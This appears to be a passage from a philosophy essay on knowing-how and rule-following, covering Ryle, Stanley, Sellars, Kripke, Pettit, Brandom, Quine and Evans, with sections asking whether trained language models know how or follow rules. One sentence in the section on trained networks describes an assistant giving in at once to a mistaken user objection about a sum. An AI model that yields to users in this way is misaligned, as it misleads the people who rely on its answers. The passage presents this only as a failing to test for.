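3. To use their knowledge of a proposition, people must consider that proposition.
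4. Considering a proposition is itself something people do.

Suppose Tom makes an omelette. He uses his knowledge of how to make one (premise 1), which is knowledge of some proposition about omelettes (premise 2). To use it, he has to consider the proposition (premise 3). But considering it is another thing he does (premise 4), so he must use his knowledge of how to consider it. That is knowledge of a second proposition, which he must also consider, and so on without end, so he never starts cooking. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any.

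Ryle's own version is about intelligent action in particular. People can consider rules intelligently or stupidly, as when they think of a rule that doesn't apply. If an act could be intelligent only because of an earlier intelligent act, there could be no first intelligent act.

He finds the same problem in reasoning, using a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more premise and still doesn't see it. No further statement of this kind will help, because what he lacks is the ability to move from some statements to another. Ryle concludes that to know a rule of inference is to be able to reason in accordance with it. (Wilfrid Sellars later raised a similar regress about how people could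 learn rules at all.)

### Blind habits and intelligent capacities

Ryle holds that doing something intelligently means doing it in a certain way, without a separate mental act alongside it. A skilled cook follows rules as she cooks but need not think of them, even though somebody could in principle explain why she tends to succeed. Other people can later work out the rules and print them in a cookbook, where they mainly help beginners, just as textbook rules for the order of adjectives help students in Hungary learn English.

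Ryle distinguishes skill from mere habit by contrasting training with drill. Drill can teach a circus seal to do complicated tricks and a recruit to march. It produces blind habits, which people and animals can perform perfectly without using intelligence. Training teaches the recruit to shoot and read maps, and through it he "becomes a judge of his own performance". He learns what counts as a mistake, how to avoid or correct one, and eventually how to teach himself.

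Smith (1988), in *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, finds a related contrast in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty between drill, which seems to produce at best copies of earlier responses, and real learning, which lets people respond in new ways to unfamiliar circumstances. Anna's speech is more than a blind habit by either standard. She orders adjectives she has never combined before, and if she says "a red small box" by mistake, she will probably notice and correct it. The line between drill and real learning is probably not sharp, since a seal may also adjust its trick to a heavier ball.

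Ryle also argues that knowing facts depends on knowing how to use them. Suppose he once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed, a village on the way, is from Henley, but he can't work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle says we would no longer say he knows the first distance. He calls having a fact without being able to use it "museum-possession", as opposed to "workshop-possession". His verdict seems too strict for a single failure, because a person can know a distance and be bad at subtraction, but it is more plausible for someone who can only repeat the number.

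### The intellectualist reply

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in a form that doesn't require anyone to consult rules. They began with grammar. If Mary knows where her piano is, she knows an answer to the question "Where is it?" If she knows who can play it, she knows an answer to "Who can play it?" They argued that "Mary knows how to swim" works in the same way:

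Mary knows how to swim if and only if there is some way of swimming that she knows she herself could use.

She needs to know only one such way, just as someone who knows one recipe knows how to make pasta. The argument from grammar is not very strong by itself. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never takes a question or a that-clause. Stanley replies that the French sentence contains an unspoken "how", but this doesn't explain the Russian verb.

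Stanley and Williamson accept premise 2 of the regress, that knowing how consists in knowing a proposition, but reject the general form of premise 1, that every action uses knowledge of how to do it. A clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy man who trips by accident doesn't. They conclude that only intentional actions require knowing how. A driver who brakes at a red light may consider the proposition that the light is red, but she need not do so intentionally, so she doesn't need to know how to consider it. The regress therefore stops after one step. Carl Ginet had already given a reason to reject premise 3, that using knowledge of a proposition requires considering it. People leaving a room use their knowledge that the knob opens the door without thinking about it.

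More recent versions of the regress replace intentional action with intelligent performance. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot may remember intelligently without intending to. If every intelligent performance draws on knowing how, and people can use their knowledge of facts intelligently or stupidly, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can reply that her remembering is intelligent only in the sense that it is evidence of her skill, as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age. But a sceptic can fairly ask what makes her good at remembering the right thing at the right moment, the ability Ryle's chess player lacked.

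Stanley replies more generally that any knowledge, practical or theoretical, needs some automatic mechanism to bring it into action, so needing one doesn't rule out practical knowledge being knowledge of facts. *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain* (Bartels and May, 2015) partly endorses this reply. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1968 that the mechanism might process rules that the person can't consciously access, which he called tacit knowledge. Ryle had dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge as an evasion, because someone could have such knowledge and still perform like a fool. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies a different account of tacit knowledge to language models.

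The two sides may partly be arguing about different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes and other instructions in order to guide action. An intellectualist who says that people use facts without considering them is not defending the view he attacked. Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, adds that Ryle was mainly interested in explaining action, not in classifying kinds of knowledge, and that Stanley and others have underestimated his argument for that reason. The regress argument refutes the idea that people must consult a rule before every intelligent act, but not the weaker claim that knowing how is a way of knowing facts.

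### The swimmer and the injured coach

Mary swims well but can't describe anything she does in the water. Intellectualists say she still knows a fact about the way she swims, namely that it is a way to swim. Stanley gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who is an expert at fighting left-handers. He can't describe his method, but he can demonstrate it and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". As Fodor argued, explaining is a separate skill, so someone can lack it and still have the knowledge. This is a good answer to the objection that Mary can't state what she knows, but it doesn't yet give a reason to think she knows a fact in addition to having the ability.

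A swimmer's former coach can explain every part of the stroke, but an injury keeps him out of the water. Early intellectualists used similar cases, such as a pianist who has lost her arms, to argue that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it. Ryle's defenders reply that the pianist still has a general ability that her circumstances prevent her from using. This reply is more plausible when the injury is temporary. A coach who never learned to swim is a different case, because he knows how people swim but not how to do it himself.

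The hardest case for intellectualism is a beginner who can't yet swim. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells him, "That is a way in which you could swim too." He believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this is a way he could swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim and might drown if he fell in.

Stanley and Williamson answer that a non-swimmer may know that a stroke is a way to swim, but not under a "practical mode of presentation". He thinks of the stroke as something he sees, while a swimmer thinks of it as something to do. Critics object that this makes the definition of knowing how circular. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the idea can't solve the problem.

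Stanley also considered doing without it, since a beginner may know only how he could swim after lessons, whereas a swimmer knows how she could swim now. But suppose a good swimmer forgets how she swims, while her body stays the same. If she watches a recording of herself from the day before, she learns that this is how she can swim now, but she might still drown.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, a swimmer represents the stroke practically if she represents it as a series of steps, each of which she can perform. This is clearer, but it means that nobody can represent a task practically without being able to do it. The remaining disagreement with Ryle is whether that ability works through a representation that can be true or false,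 which observing someone swim will not settle.

Neither side counts ability alone as knowing how. Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie unconsciously taps on the packet whenever she smokes, and he can't stand the tapping. She reliably annoys him without knowing how to, presumably because she doesn't know that the tapping is what bothers him and so can't use it on purpose.

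### H.M. and the mirror

The best-known evidence that skill and factual knowledge are separate comes from a patient called H.M. Surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including the hippocampus, and afterwards he couldn't form lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star with a pencil while he could see the star and his arm only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he never remembered having done the task before and it didn't even feel familiar.

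Psychologists concluded that the brain has a declarative system for facts and a separate procedural system for skills, and some described the difference in Ryle's terms. H.M. was better at mirror drawing on the third day than on the first, but he knew no more facts about it, so he can't have improved by learning facts.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time. He couldn't have started without them. They also cite a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose function nobody could guess. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools and their use again each day. Tennis players don't need such reminders because they remember what a racket is for.

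Stanley and Krakauer hold that a skilled person knows what to do to initiate the activity. An archer knows that she can start shooting by fitting an arrow into the bow, and a sailor knows what to do first in a storm or in calm weather. This knowledge gives people voluntary control over their skills, which is why an expert can make mistakes on purpose, as Ryle's clown does. H.M. improved instead in what they call motor acuity. His movements became more precise, much as people get better with practice at judging the angle of a line. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skill requires both motor acuity and a growing knowledge of facts about which action to choose.

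The point about instructions is weaker for mirror drawing than for the tools. The instructions may only have told H.M. which task Milner wanted him to do, and even a concert pianist needs to know which piece to play. In the tool study, the patients had to learn what the tools were for. But this shows only that they needed some facts to act, not that their improvement consisted in learning facts, and Stanley and Krakauer accept that acuity may involve no knowledge of facts.

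The claim that H.M. couldn't acquire motor skills also depends on a demanding definition of skill. Ryle might have accepted that definition, because moving more precisely is not in itself an intelligent capacity. Krakauer and a colleague had found that healthy people adapt to distortions like a mirror even when the adaptation works against what they are trying to do. In Ryle's terms, such learning is closer to drill than to training. H.M.'s case is therefore good evidence that part of a skill can improve without new factual memories, but it is not a clear example of what Ryle meant by knowing how.

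### Do trained systems know how?

Training a neural network resembles drill in that the network has no say in what counts as a mistake, but Ryle distinguishes drill from training mainly by what each produces. By his standard, a trained system would need to handle cases unlike those in its training, and detect and correct its own mistakes. The Pythia models meet a mild version of the first requirement, because even early in training they usually ordered adjectives correctly in pairs they hadn't seen. That experiment didn't test whether they could detect their own mistakes.

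*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Ryle to argue that language models already have "intellectual powers", by which it means the capacity for complex performances governed by rules. It also considers how to distinguish such a performance from a child's recitation of the multiplication table. Ryle's example of the road to Henley suggests checking whether a model uses what it has stored to solve related problems and to criticise false answers, including its own.

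Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two practical tasks and recorded whether their actions worked and whether their explanations were sound. In one task, the model tried to make code run faster by choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network.

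| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fetches data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In a training case, the model correctly worked out that its earlier change had made training unstable, but its fix failed, and the error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

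Chacón Sartori describes the compiler result as knowing how without knowing that, and the training result as knowing that without knowing how. The training case resembles Ryle's chess player, who knows the right maxims but makes the wrong move. The compiler result is harder to classify because the paper also calls these successes lucky, and a lucky success doesn't demonstrate know-how. If many of the available settings would have made the code faster, 72 per cent might not take much skill. In further experiments, the models did worse when they received more feedback, which counts against know-how by Ryle's standard. The case studies used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better.

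The paper also concludes that the models don't act on their explanations, but success rates can't establish this. A treatment can fail even when a doctor chose it because of a correct diagnosis. To find out whether a model acts on its explanation, researchers would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes too.

The intellectualist's test instead requires a system to know, of some way of doing the task, that it is a way for it to do the task, and to represent this practically. Pavese's comparison with programs does not show that a neural network passes this test, because nobody writes the steps of the task into the network, and its weights may produce the right behaviour without representing any steps. The philosopher Michael Devitt, whom Bartels and May discuss, distinguishes rules that a system represents and applies from rules that are built into how it works. He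 thinks that an ant finding its way home may need only the second sort, and that it would be soft-minded to credit the ant with attitudes to propositions just because it has this skill.

Intellectualists who follow Stanley and Krakauer would also require voluntary control. A network that only predicts the next position of a planet can't make a wrong prediction on purpose. A chat assistant may be able to give a wrong answer on request, though this alone doesn't show that it acts intentionally. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart likewise holds that skills, unlike mere abilities, are under some cognitive control. He denies that any current or near-future algorithm has the kind of understanding that consists in such skills, but thinks that people can use algorithms to improve their own understanding.

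Whether Claude passes the intellectualist's test for knowing how to add depends on what counts as believing that a method works. Claude described carrying the one but had used a different method. Ball players make a similar mistake when they believe that they watch the ball the whole time, since they shift their gaze ahead of it to catch it. Intellectualists don't want to deny that these players know how to catch. Some reply, following Robert Stalnaker, that a player believes a method works if she is disposed to act in ways that would get her what she wants if the method did work. On this account, Claude could believe that its actual method works without being able to describe it, but only if it wants something. On a stricter account, where believing something requires acknowledging it, neither Claude nor the ball player would believe that their actual method works.

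## Conforming to a rule and obeying it

Saying that Anna follows the rule for adjectives could mean either that her phrases match the rule or that she knows the rule and applies it. Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, argued that neither description fits someone learning a first language, because the first is too weak and the second leads to a regress.

### Sellars's regress

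Sellars begins with the seemingly harmless thesis that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions. Obeying a rule means doing what it requires because the rule requires it, so a person has to understand a rule before she can obey it.

1. Learning a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. To obey a rule, a person must understand a statement of it.
3. A rule for the word "red", such as "Say 'red' only of red things", is a sentence about that word. It belongs to a language for talking about the first language, which logicians call a metalanguage.
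4. So nobody can learn a language without already knowing its metalanguage.
5. The metalanguage has rules too, so nobody can learn it without already knowing a language for talking about *it*, and so on without end.

Someone who knows English can learn French from a textbook written in English, but a baby doesn't yet know any language a textbook could be written in. This regress is about how learning could begin, whereas Ryle's was about acting on knowledge one already has. In *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, Huemer (2020) concludes that nobody could have created the first language by stating its rules. People played soccer before anyone wrote a rulebook, and grammarians likewise describe a practice that already exists.

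One way to stop the regress is to say that learners only need to conform to the rules. A person conforms to a rule if she does what it requires, for any reason or none, so she need not understand it. But a machine that shuffles words at random can also conform. If speakers did no more than this, the rules would not explain why they talk as they do. Falling chalk conforms to the law of gravity without getting anything right, so conformity alone would also make it hard to explain why "a red small box" is a mistake.

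### Bees, clocks and children

Sellars's third option is pattern-governed behaviour. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement strengthened the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because of an intention to produce the pattern.

His model is the dance of the bees. A bee that returns from a field of clover makes a series of turns and wiggles that other bees use to find the food. We naturally say that she makes a particular turn because it belongs to the dance, although she presumably has no idea of the dance as a whole and isn't trying to perform it. Evolution explains how this can be true. Colonies whose foragers danced in this way found more food and left more descendants, while a dance with the wrong turns would have sent bees to the wrong place. The bee makes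 the turn today because of the role such turns played in whole dances in the past. The pattern therefore helps to explain her behaviour even though no one intended the pattern.

Akagi (2009) points out in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* that the steady acceleration of a falling body is not pattern-governed, because nothing selected for it. Akagi does count the chimes of a well-kept clock as pattern-governed, because its designer, maker and keeper select for accurate timing. This stretches the definition, since a clockmaker can build the mechanism from a plan without reinforcing anything.

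Parents can deliberately train a child to fit a pattern, as natural selection shaped bees to fit one. Sellars distinguishes two kinds of rule to explain how. An ought-to-do rule tells people how to act, as in "If you have made a promise, keep it". An ought-to-be rule describes how things should be, as in "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour", and a clock can satisfy it without understanding anything. "Children ought to call red things red" is an ought-to-be rule for the child. Her parents understand it and conclude that they ought to encourage her when she says "red" of a tomato and correct her when she says it of a lime. They intend her speech to fit the pattern, but she doesn't need to intend this herself. The regress stops because only the trainers need to understand the rule.

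Sellars thinks every language involves three kinds of pattern-governed behaviour. Speakers respond to what they perceive with words, as when they see a table and say "This is a table". They move from some words to others, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". And they move from words to action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. Much of the training is learning what to avoid, such as saying that it is both raining and not raining. The patterns can go beyond routines to include what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, so Anna's speech can be pattern-governed even when she combines two adjectives for the first time.

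If every learner needs a trainer who already understands the rules, the regress returns, because the first parents would also have needed trainers. Sellars can appeal to the bees again, since he allows patterns to arise by natural selection. Early humans could have reinforced one another's calls long before any of them thought about what a call ought to mean. This is plausible, though it leaves the origin of language as a question about prehistory. Gauker (2025) makes the more basic objection that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves and transitions on which the meaning of an expression is supposed to depend.

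### From pattern to rule

In Sellars's view, a child's first noises are not yet words in the full sense. They become words once she has a practical grasp of how they work in the language. She also learns to talk about language itself. She can say that her brother used the wrong word, notice that she did so herself, and eventually propose new standards. Having been trained by others, she can now train others and herself. An editor who changes "less people" to "fewer people" because she accepts a rule about countable nouns is obeying that rule. Sellars holds that children gradually develop the ability to talk about language along with the rest of language, not after they have mastered it.

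Even an adult doesn't obey a rule each time she draws an inference. Sellars imagines two men who both say "All men are mortal" and then "No non-mortals are men". Jones simply infers the second statement from the first. Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first, that anyone entitled to the first is entitled to the second, and that he may therefore state the second. Only Jones infers one statement from the other, but Smith's reasoning about his entitlements also contains an inference that he simply makes. A rule-obeyer can stop and check a move against a rule, but most of her moves remain pattern-governed. A person can also obey one rule and be merely pattern-governed with respect to another. Anna may avoid saying "less people" because she was taught not to, yet put her adjectives in the usual order without knowing of any rule for it.

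### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas into a theory of meaning, uses a parrot to ask what training alone can achieve. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, he imagines that the parrot has been trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red, in exactly the circumstances in which a human observer would say it. The parrot and the human then share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, which means they dependably respond to red things in one way and to other things differently. A thermostat has such a disposition towards cold.

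The parrot's squawk means something to us but nothing to the parrot. Brandom explains the difference by saying that grasping a concept means having a practical mastery of the inferences it is involved in. Someone who says "That's red" knows that the thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that anything scarlet is red. She need not be able to list these inferences, as long as she can make them and object when others get them wrong.

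A trainer could teach the parrot to add "That's coloured" after "That's red". This wouldn't satisfy Brandom, because he thinks inference belongs to a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises the practice, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and the other participants keep score of what each speaker is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. If Anna says a box is red and it turns out to be green, she has to take her statement back, and people may trust her less next time.

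Brandom's account has two parts, skill at inference and standing in a practice. The parrot in his example has neither, so the example can't show which of them understanding depends on. The question is harder to avoid with language models, because they are much better at inference than any parrot and it is unclear whether they have any standing.

### Plus and quus

Sellars and Brandom both assume that there is a fact about which pattern a learner has picked up. Wittgenstein raised a doubt about this in the *Philosophical Investigations*, and Saul Kripke turned it into an arithmetical puzzle in 1982. He defined an operation called quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes with the sign ⊕:

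x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 56 | 111 | 111 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose Octavia has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic says that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as before. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Octavia must make it false, and her past answers can't do so because they fit both operations. Doing more sums won't help, because the sceptic can propose another operation that matches addition up to a million and then gives 5. For any finite list of answers, infinitely many operations agree on the whole list and differ later.

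The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through the facts that Octavia might cite. She might say that she learned a general instruction, such as to count out both heaps together. But the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction, since she has also used the word "count" only finitely often. She might say that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. Kripke objects that some numbers are so large that she has no disposition to add them, so the sceptic can claim that her rule differs from addition for those numbers. He also objects that a disposition concerns what she would say, while the question is what she *should* say. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give answers that are wrong.

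The sceptic lets Octavia remember everything she ever did or thought, so the argument doesn't depend on poor memory. If Octavia still can't find the fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one, and the same argument then applies to every word anybody uses. Kripke calls this conclusion intolerable. The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein is to give up on finding such a fact and look instead at when a community is willing to say that a person means addition. In practice, the community says so when the person's answers agree with those most people would give.

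### Pettit's answer

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) tries to show that people really do follow rules, including rules they can't define. He thinks following a rule means consciously and intentionally trying to conform to it, while knowing that one may fail. Often people let habit take over, as a cowboy strolls behind a herd that is going the right way. They are still following the rule if they would notice something going wrong and step in. This fits Sellars's Jones, who simply makes inferences but could check them.

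Pettit imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and adds three ordinary practices one at a time. The first is sensitisation. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors whatever their colour or size, and Pettit would say that the pigeon, or a simple robot that did the same, believes that a door is triangular. But neither can think about triangularity itself. The property is represented *in* the pigeon but not *for* it, meaning that the pigeon can't consult it.

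The second practice is joint action. To hunt together for a kind of animal, say tigroos, the creatures must each have some idea of that kind, and a word for it would help. They can now think about the kind as well as about particular animals. But they still can't use the word incorrectly. If one says "tigroo" and another doesn't, they may just shrug and walk away, each using the word as he feels inclined.

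Teaching supplies the missing standard, by which each person's own inclinations can be wrong. A teacher and a pupil assume that they are trying to recognise the same thing, so when they disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken. They look for something that could have misled one of them, such as distance, poor light or colour blindness. If they find nothing obvious, they ask what most others would say. They defer to the majority because its view is evidence about the animal, and not merely to get along.

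Pettit's account explains very well how a creature could come to treat its own responses as fallible, but it is less clear that it defeats the sceptic. Everyone in the community has dealt with only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask why they are not all following a shared version of quus. Pettit can answer that the right sum is what competent people would give if nothing hindered them. But for numbers too long to read in a lifetime, the shortness of life would have to count as a hindrance, and we would need to say how people would calculate without it. The philosopher Alexander Miller has also suggested that Pettit's account may be circular, because it could presuppose the ability to follow rules. Still, it is more useful than Kripke's puzzle for deciding whether a particular creature follows a rule, because the puzzle applies equally to everyone.

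### Is a trained network pattern-governed?

Training a network seems close to what Sellars described. When developers train a language model by reward, the model writes an answer, a person or another program scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process is selective reinforcement, almost as Sellars worded it. The earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text, is more like constant correction, but it still explains why the model's phrases fit the pattern. Pythia puts size before colour because weights that produced this order gave better predictions.

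Training in the prediction stage resembles the evolution of the bee dance more than it resembles parenting, because nobody needs to have thought about adjective order. Reward by human raters is closer to parenting, although the raters may reward an answer without being able to say what is good about it. In both cases the network is a better example of pattern-governed behaviour than Akagi's clock, because no one designs the steps it uses to produce its answers.

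The quus problem limits what reinforcement can explain. Suppose a network that learned to add from numbers below 57 is given 68 and 57. Its weights determine its output, but no training example rewarded or punished an answer to a sum like this. If it outputs 5, the training record alone can't show whether it failed at addition or succeeded at quus. We might learn which operation it carries out by examining what causes its answers inside the network. Its trainers would call 5 a mistake because they wanted addition, so the standard of correctness is theirs. The standard for a small child likewise comes from her parents, who know what she ought to say before she does.

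To obey the rule in Sellars's sense, the network would have to represent the rule, judge its own outputs by it and change them because of that judgment. Reciting the rule is not enough, because Song and colleagues found that a model's statements about grammar are poor evidence of what guides its own sentences. A better test would be to give a model an invented rule, such as "put colour before size", and see whether it applies the rule to new phrases and catches its own mistakes. Its training to follow instructions would not count against it, because on Sellars's account human obedience rests on trained patterns too.

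Pettit's story suggests another test, which is how an assistant responds when a user objects to a sum. If it gives in at once to a mistaken objection, it is only trying to agree with the user. If it rechecks the sum and stands by it, but corrects a real error when the user points one out, it behaves much more as if there were something to get right. Huemer similarly holds that following a rule takes resilience as well as a readiness to adjust to other people.

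### Do language models make commitments?

If having a concept consists in mastering inferences, a system trained only on text may be able to acquire concepts. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's inferentialism suits language models better than theories in which words get their meaning by standing for things. They locate norms in training by human feedback, but admit that the theory fits awkwardly with the way models process language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also favors theories of meaning that weaken the direct link between words and the world, including inferentialism.

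Text-only models have an obvious gap by Sellars's standards, because they move from words to words but don't respond to tables or raise hands. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge this by distinguishing versions of Brandom's view. One version, strong inferentialism, includes the situations in which people say things and what they do as a result, and they think models that also process images could meet it. So the gap is a reason to doubt that a text-only model has the concept of red, but not a reason to doubt that a trained system could have it.

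The more serious objection is about commitment. *Asymmetric Communication* holds that models "generate candidate moves in the inferential game" while people decide what standing those moves have. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, asks whether a model could be a genuine user of language without being responsible for what it produces. His later *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour alone can't show that they understand, because understanding depends on a normative status that current models lack. Peter Wolfendale takes a friendlier view, which Belshaw sums up in the title of his post, *LLMs are "in the game", even if they're not strictly playing it*.

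Sambrotta is right that fluent output doesn't amount to a commitment. If a customer reads in a chat assistant's reply that a shop is open and then finds it shut, he may blame the company that made the assistant, or himself for trusting it. The assistant loses nothing, and may have no record of the conversation the next day. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also treats accountability as the central issue, since a model can refer successfully to something and still produce false or unstable statements about it.

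But a system without this status might still understand what it says. A six-year-old who signs a contract isn't bound by it, yet she may know that "I owe you ten pounds" means she has to hand over ten pounds. Brandom could reply that her family holds her to her word in other ways, and that she learned what owing is because they did. That is probably how children learn it, but the two sides disagree about whether it is the *only* way to learn it. Brandom's definition of understanding can't settle this, because it already includes taking part in the practice.

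## Tacit knowledge, in speakers and in neural networks

Sellars explained why Anna's speech fits a pattern without having to say what her training had changed inside her. The linguist Noam Chomsky was mainly interested in what is inside the speaker. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he held that every speaker has mastered a grammar, a finite system of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and how their parts fit together. Speakers know this grammar tacitly, meaning that they use it to produce and understand new sentences but can't state its rules.

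Anna clearly knows some facts about particular sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of knowing that "Mary had a little lamb" is ambiguous, since Mary may have owned the lamb or eaten some. Chomsky also said that speakers know the rules behind such facts, which is much harder to establish.

### Quine's Danish schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one set of rules the speaker's own. He imagined two English grammars with different rules that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each set *guides* only the boys who learned it, since only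 they know those rules and can state them. Both sets also fit the speech of native English speakers, but guide none of them.

Chomsky needed something between fitting a rule and being guided by it, and Quine asked what would count as evidence for this intermediate relation. This is in one way harder than the quus problem, because plus and quus give different answers for large enough numbers, while Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. Nothing Anna says could be evidence for one grammar over the other.

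For example, one grammar might build "small red box" out of "small" and "red box", and the other out of "small red" and "box". Asking Anna which is right won't help, because we don't yet know what the question means. Quine did allow that speakers' readiness to transform sentences in some ways and not others might let us tell the two grammars apart. Linguists use tests of roughly this kind. If Anna says "I wanted the small red box, but he gave me the large one", where "one" can stand for "red box", that is some evidence that she treats "red box" as a unit.

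Chomsky replied that linguists, like all scientists, have to choose between theories on incomplete evidence. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that this answered Quine adequately, but argues that it didn't. Chomsky was right that incomplete evidence is not a special problem for linguistics. But a defender of the other grammar can add a rule about "one" so that both grammars permit exactly the same sentences. If the grammars still differ as accounts of Anna, they must differ about what causes her to speak as she does.

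### Stored rules and beliefs

Even if Anna's brain stores a rule about adjectives, it would be odd to say that she believes it. The philosopher Gareth Evans explained why with an example that Wright (1986) retells in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A rat fell ill after eating a certain food and now avoids it. A person who believes a food is poisonous can do more than avoid it. Depending on what else she believes and wants, she can keep it away from her family, slip it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up her resistance. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, so calling that state a belief, as we casually might, adds nothing.

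Anna's stored rule seems to be in the same position, because it only helps her with sentences. Wright asks what desire could explain why she uses the rule this way, and what she would do with it if she wanted something else, and he finds no answer. John Campbell had objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as the plot of *Bleak House*, is not much use either. Wright replies that what a person does with such knowledge still depends on her other beliefs and desires. She could use the plot to pass an exam or spoil the ending for a friend.

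Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a similar distinction. He thought that subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves, lack two features of beliefs. People normally have conscious access to what they believe, so a cooperative adult who believes something will say so when asked. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, meaning almost any belief can lead to almost any other if the person has suitable further beliefs.

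In his best example, your brain stores a grammatical rule *r*, and you come to believe that if *r* is a rule of English, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that he is, because the stored rule can't combine with your new belief. A linguist who believes that *r* is a rule of English will draw the conclusion at once.

Stich found the same isolation in vision. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Something in them had evidently registered her pupil size. Yet if one of these men noticed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph, he would be unlikely to infer that the photographer had enlarged several of her features.

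Conscious access and inferential integration don't have to occur together. A later post on the Philosophy of Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a grammatical principle holds but isn't disposed to infer anything about Chomsky from it. Philosophers may disagree about whether this person believes the principle. For machines, integration is the more useful mark because researchers can test for it without first determining whether a machine is conscious.

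### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans concluded that tacit knowledge is a disposition with a particular kind of internal cause, rather than a belief. He illustrated this with a language of ten names and ten predicates, in which each of the hundred sentences joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald". One theory of the language lists the meaning of every sentence. Another gives the meaning of each of the twenty words and adds a rule for combining them. The two theories give the same results for every sentence, as Quine's grammars do.

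Evans answers that a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if she has twenty internal states, one for each word. Two of these states explain how she reacts to any given sentence, and each state plays a part in ten sentences. A second speaker, who had learned the sentences one at a time, would have a hundred separate states. Unlike the second speaker, the first would understand "John is bald" on first hearing if she had met both words in other sentences. If an injury destroyed her state for "John", she would lose all ten sentences about John at once, while the second speaker could lose just one of them.

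This is a good reply to Quine because it names observable evidence that doesn't depend on which sentences a speaker accepts. But Wright doubts that the evidence supports talk of knowledge. It concerns causes, which we could describe directly by listing the hundred meanings and adding that a single brain state contributes to all the sentences about John. Wright asks why we should also say that this state amounts to knowing whom "John" refers to. He also notes that the word-by-word theory has twenty-one principles but Evans mentions only twenty states, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the rule for combining words.

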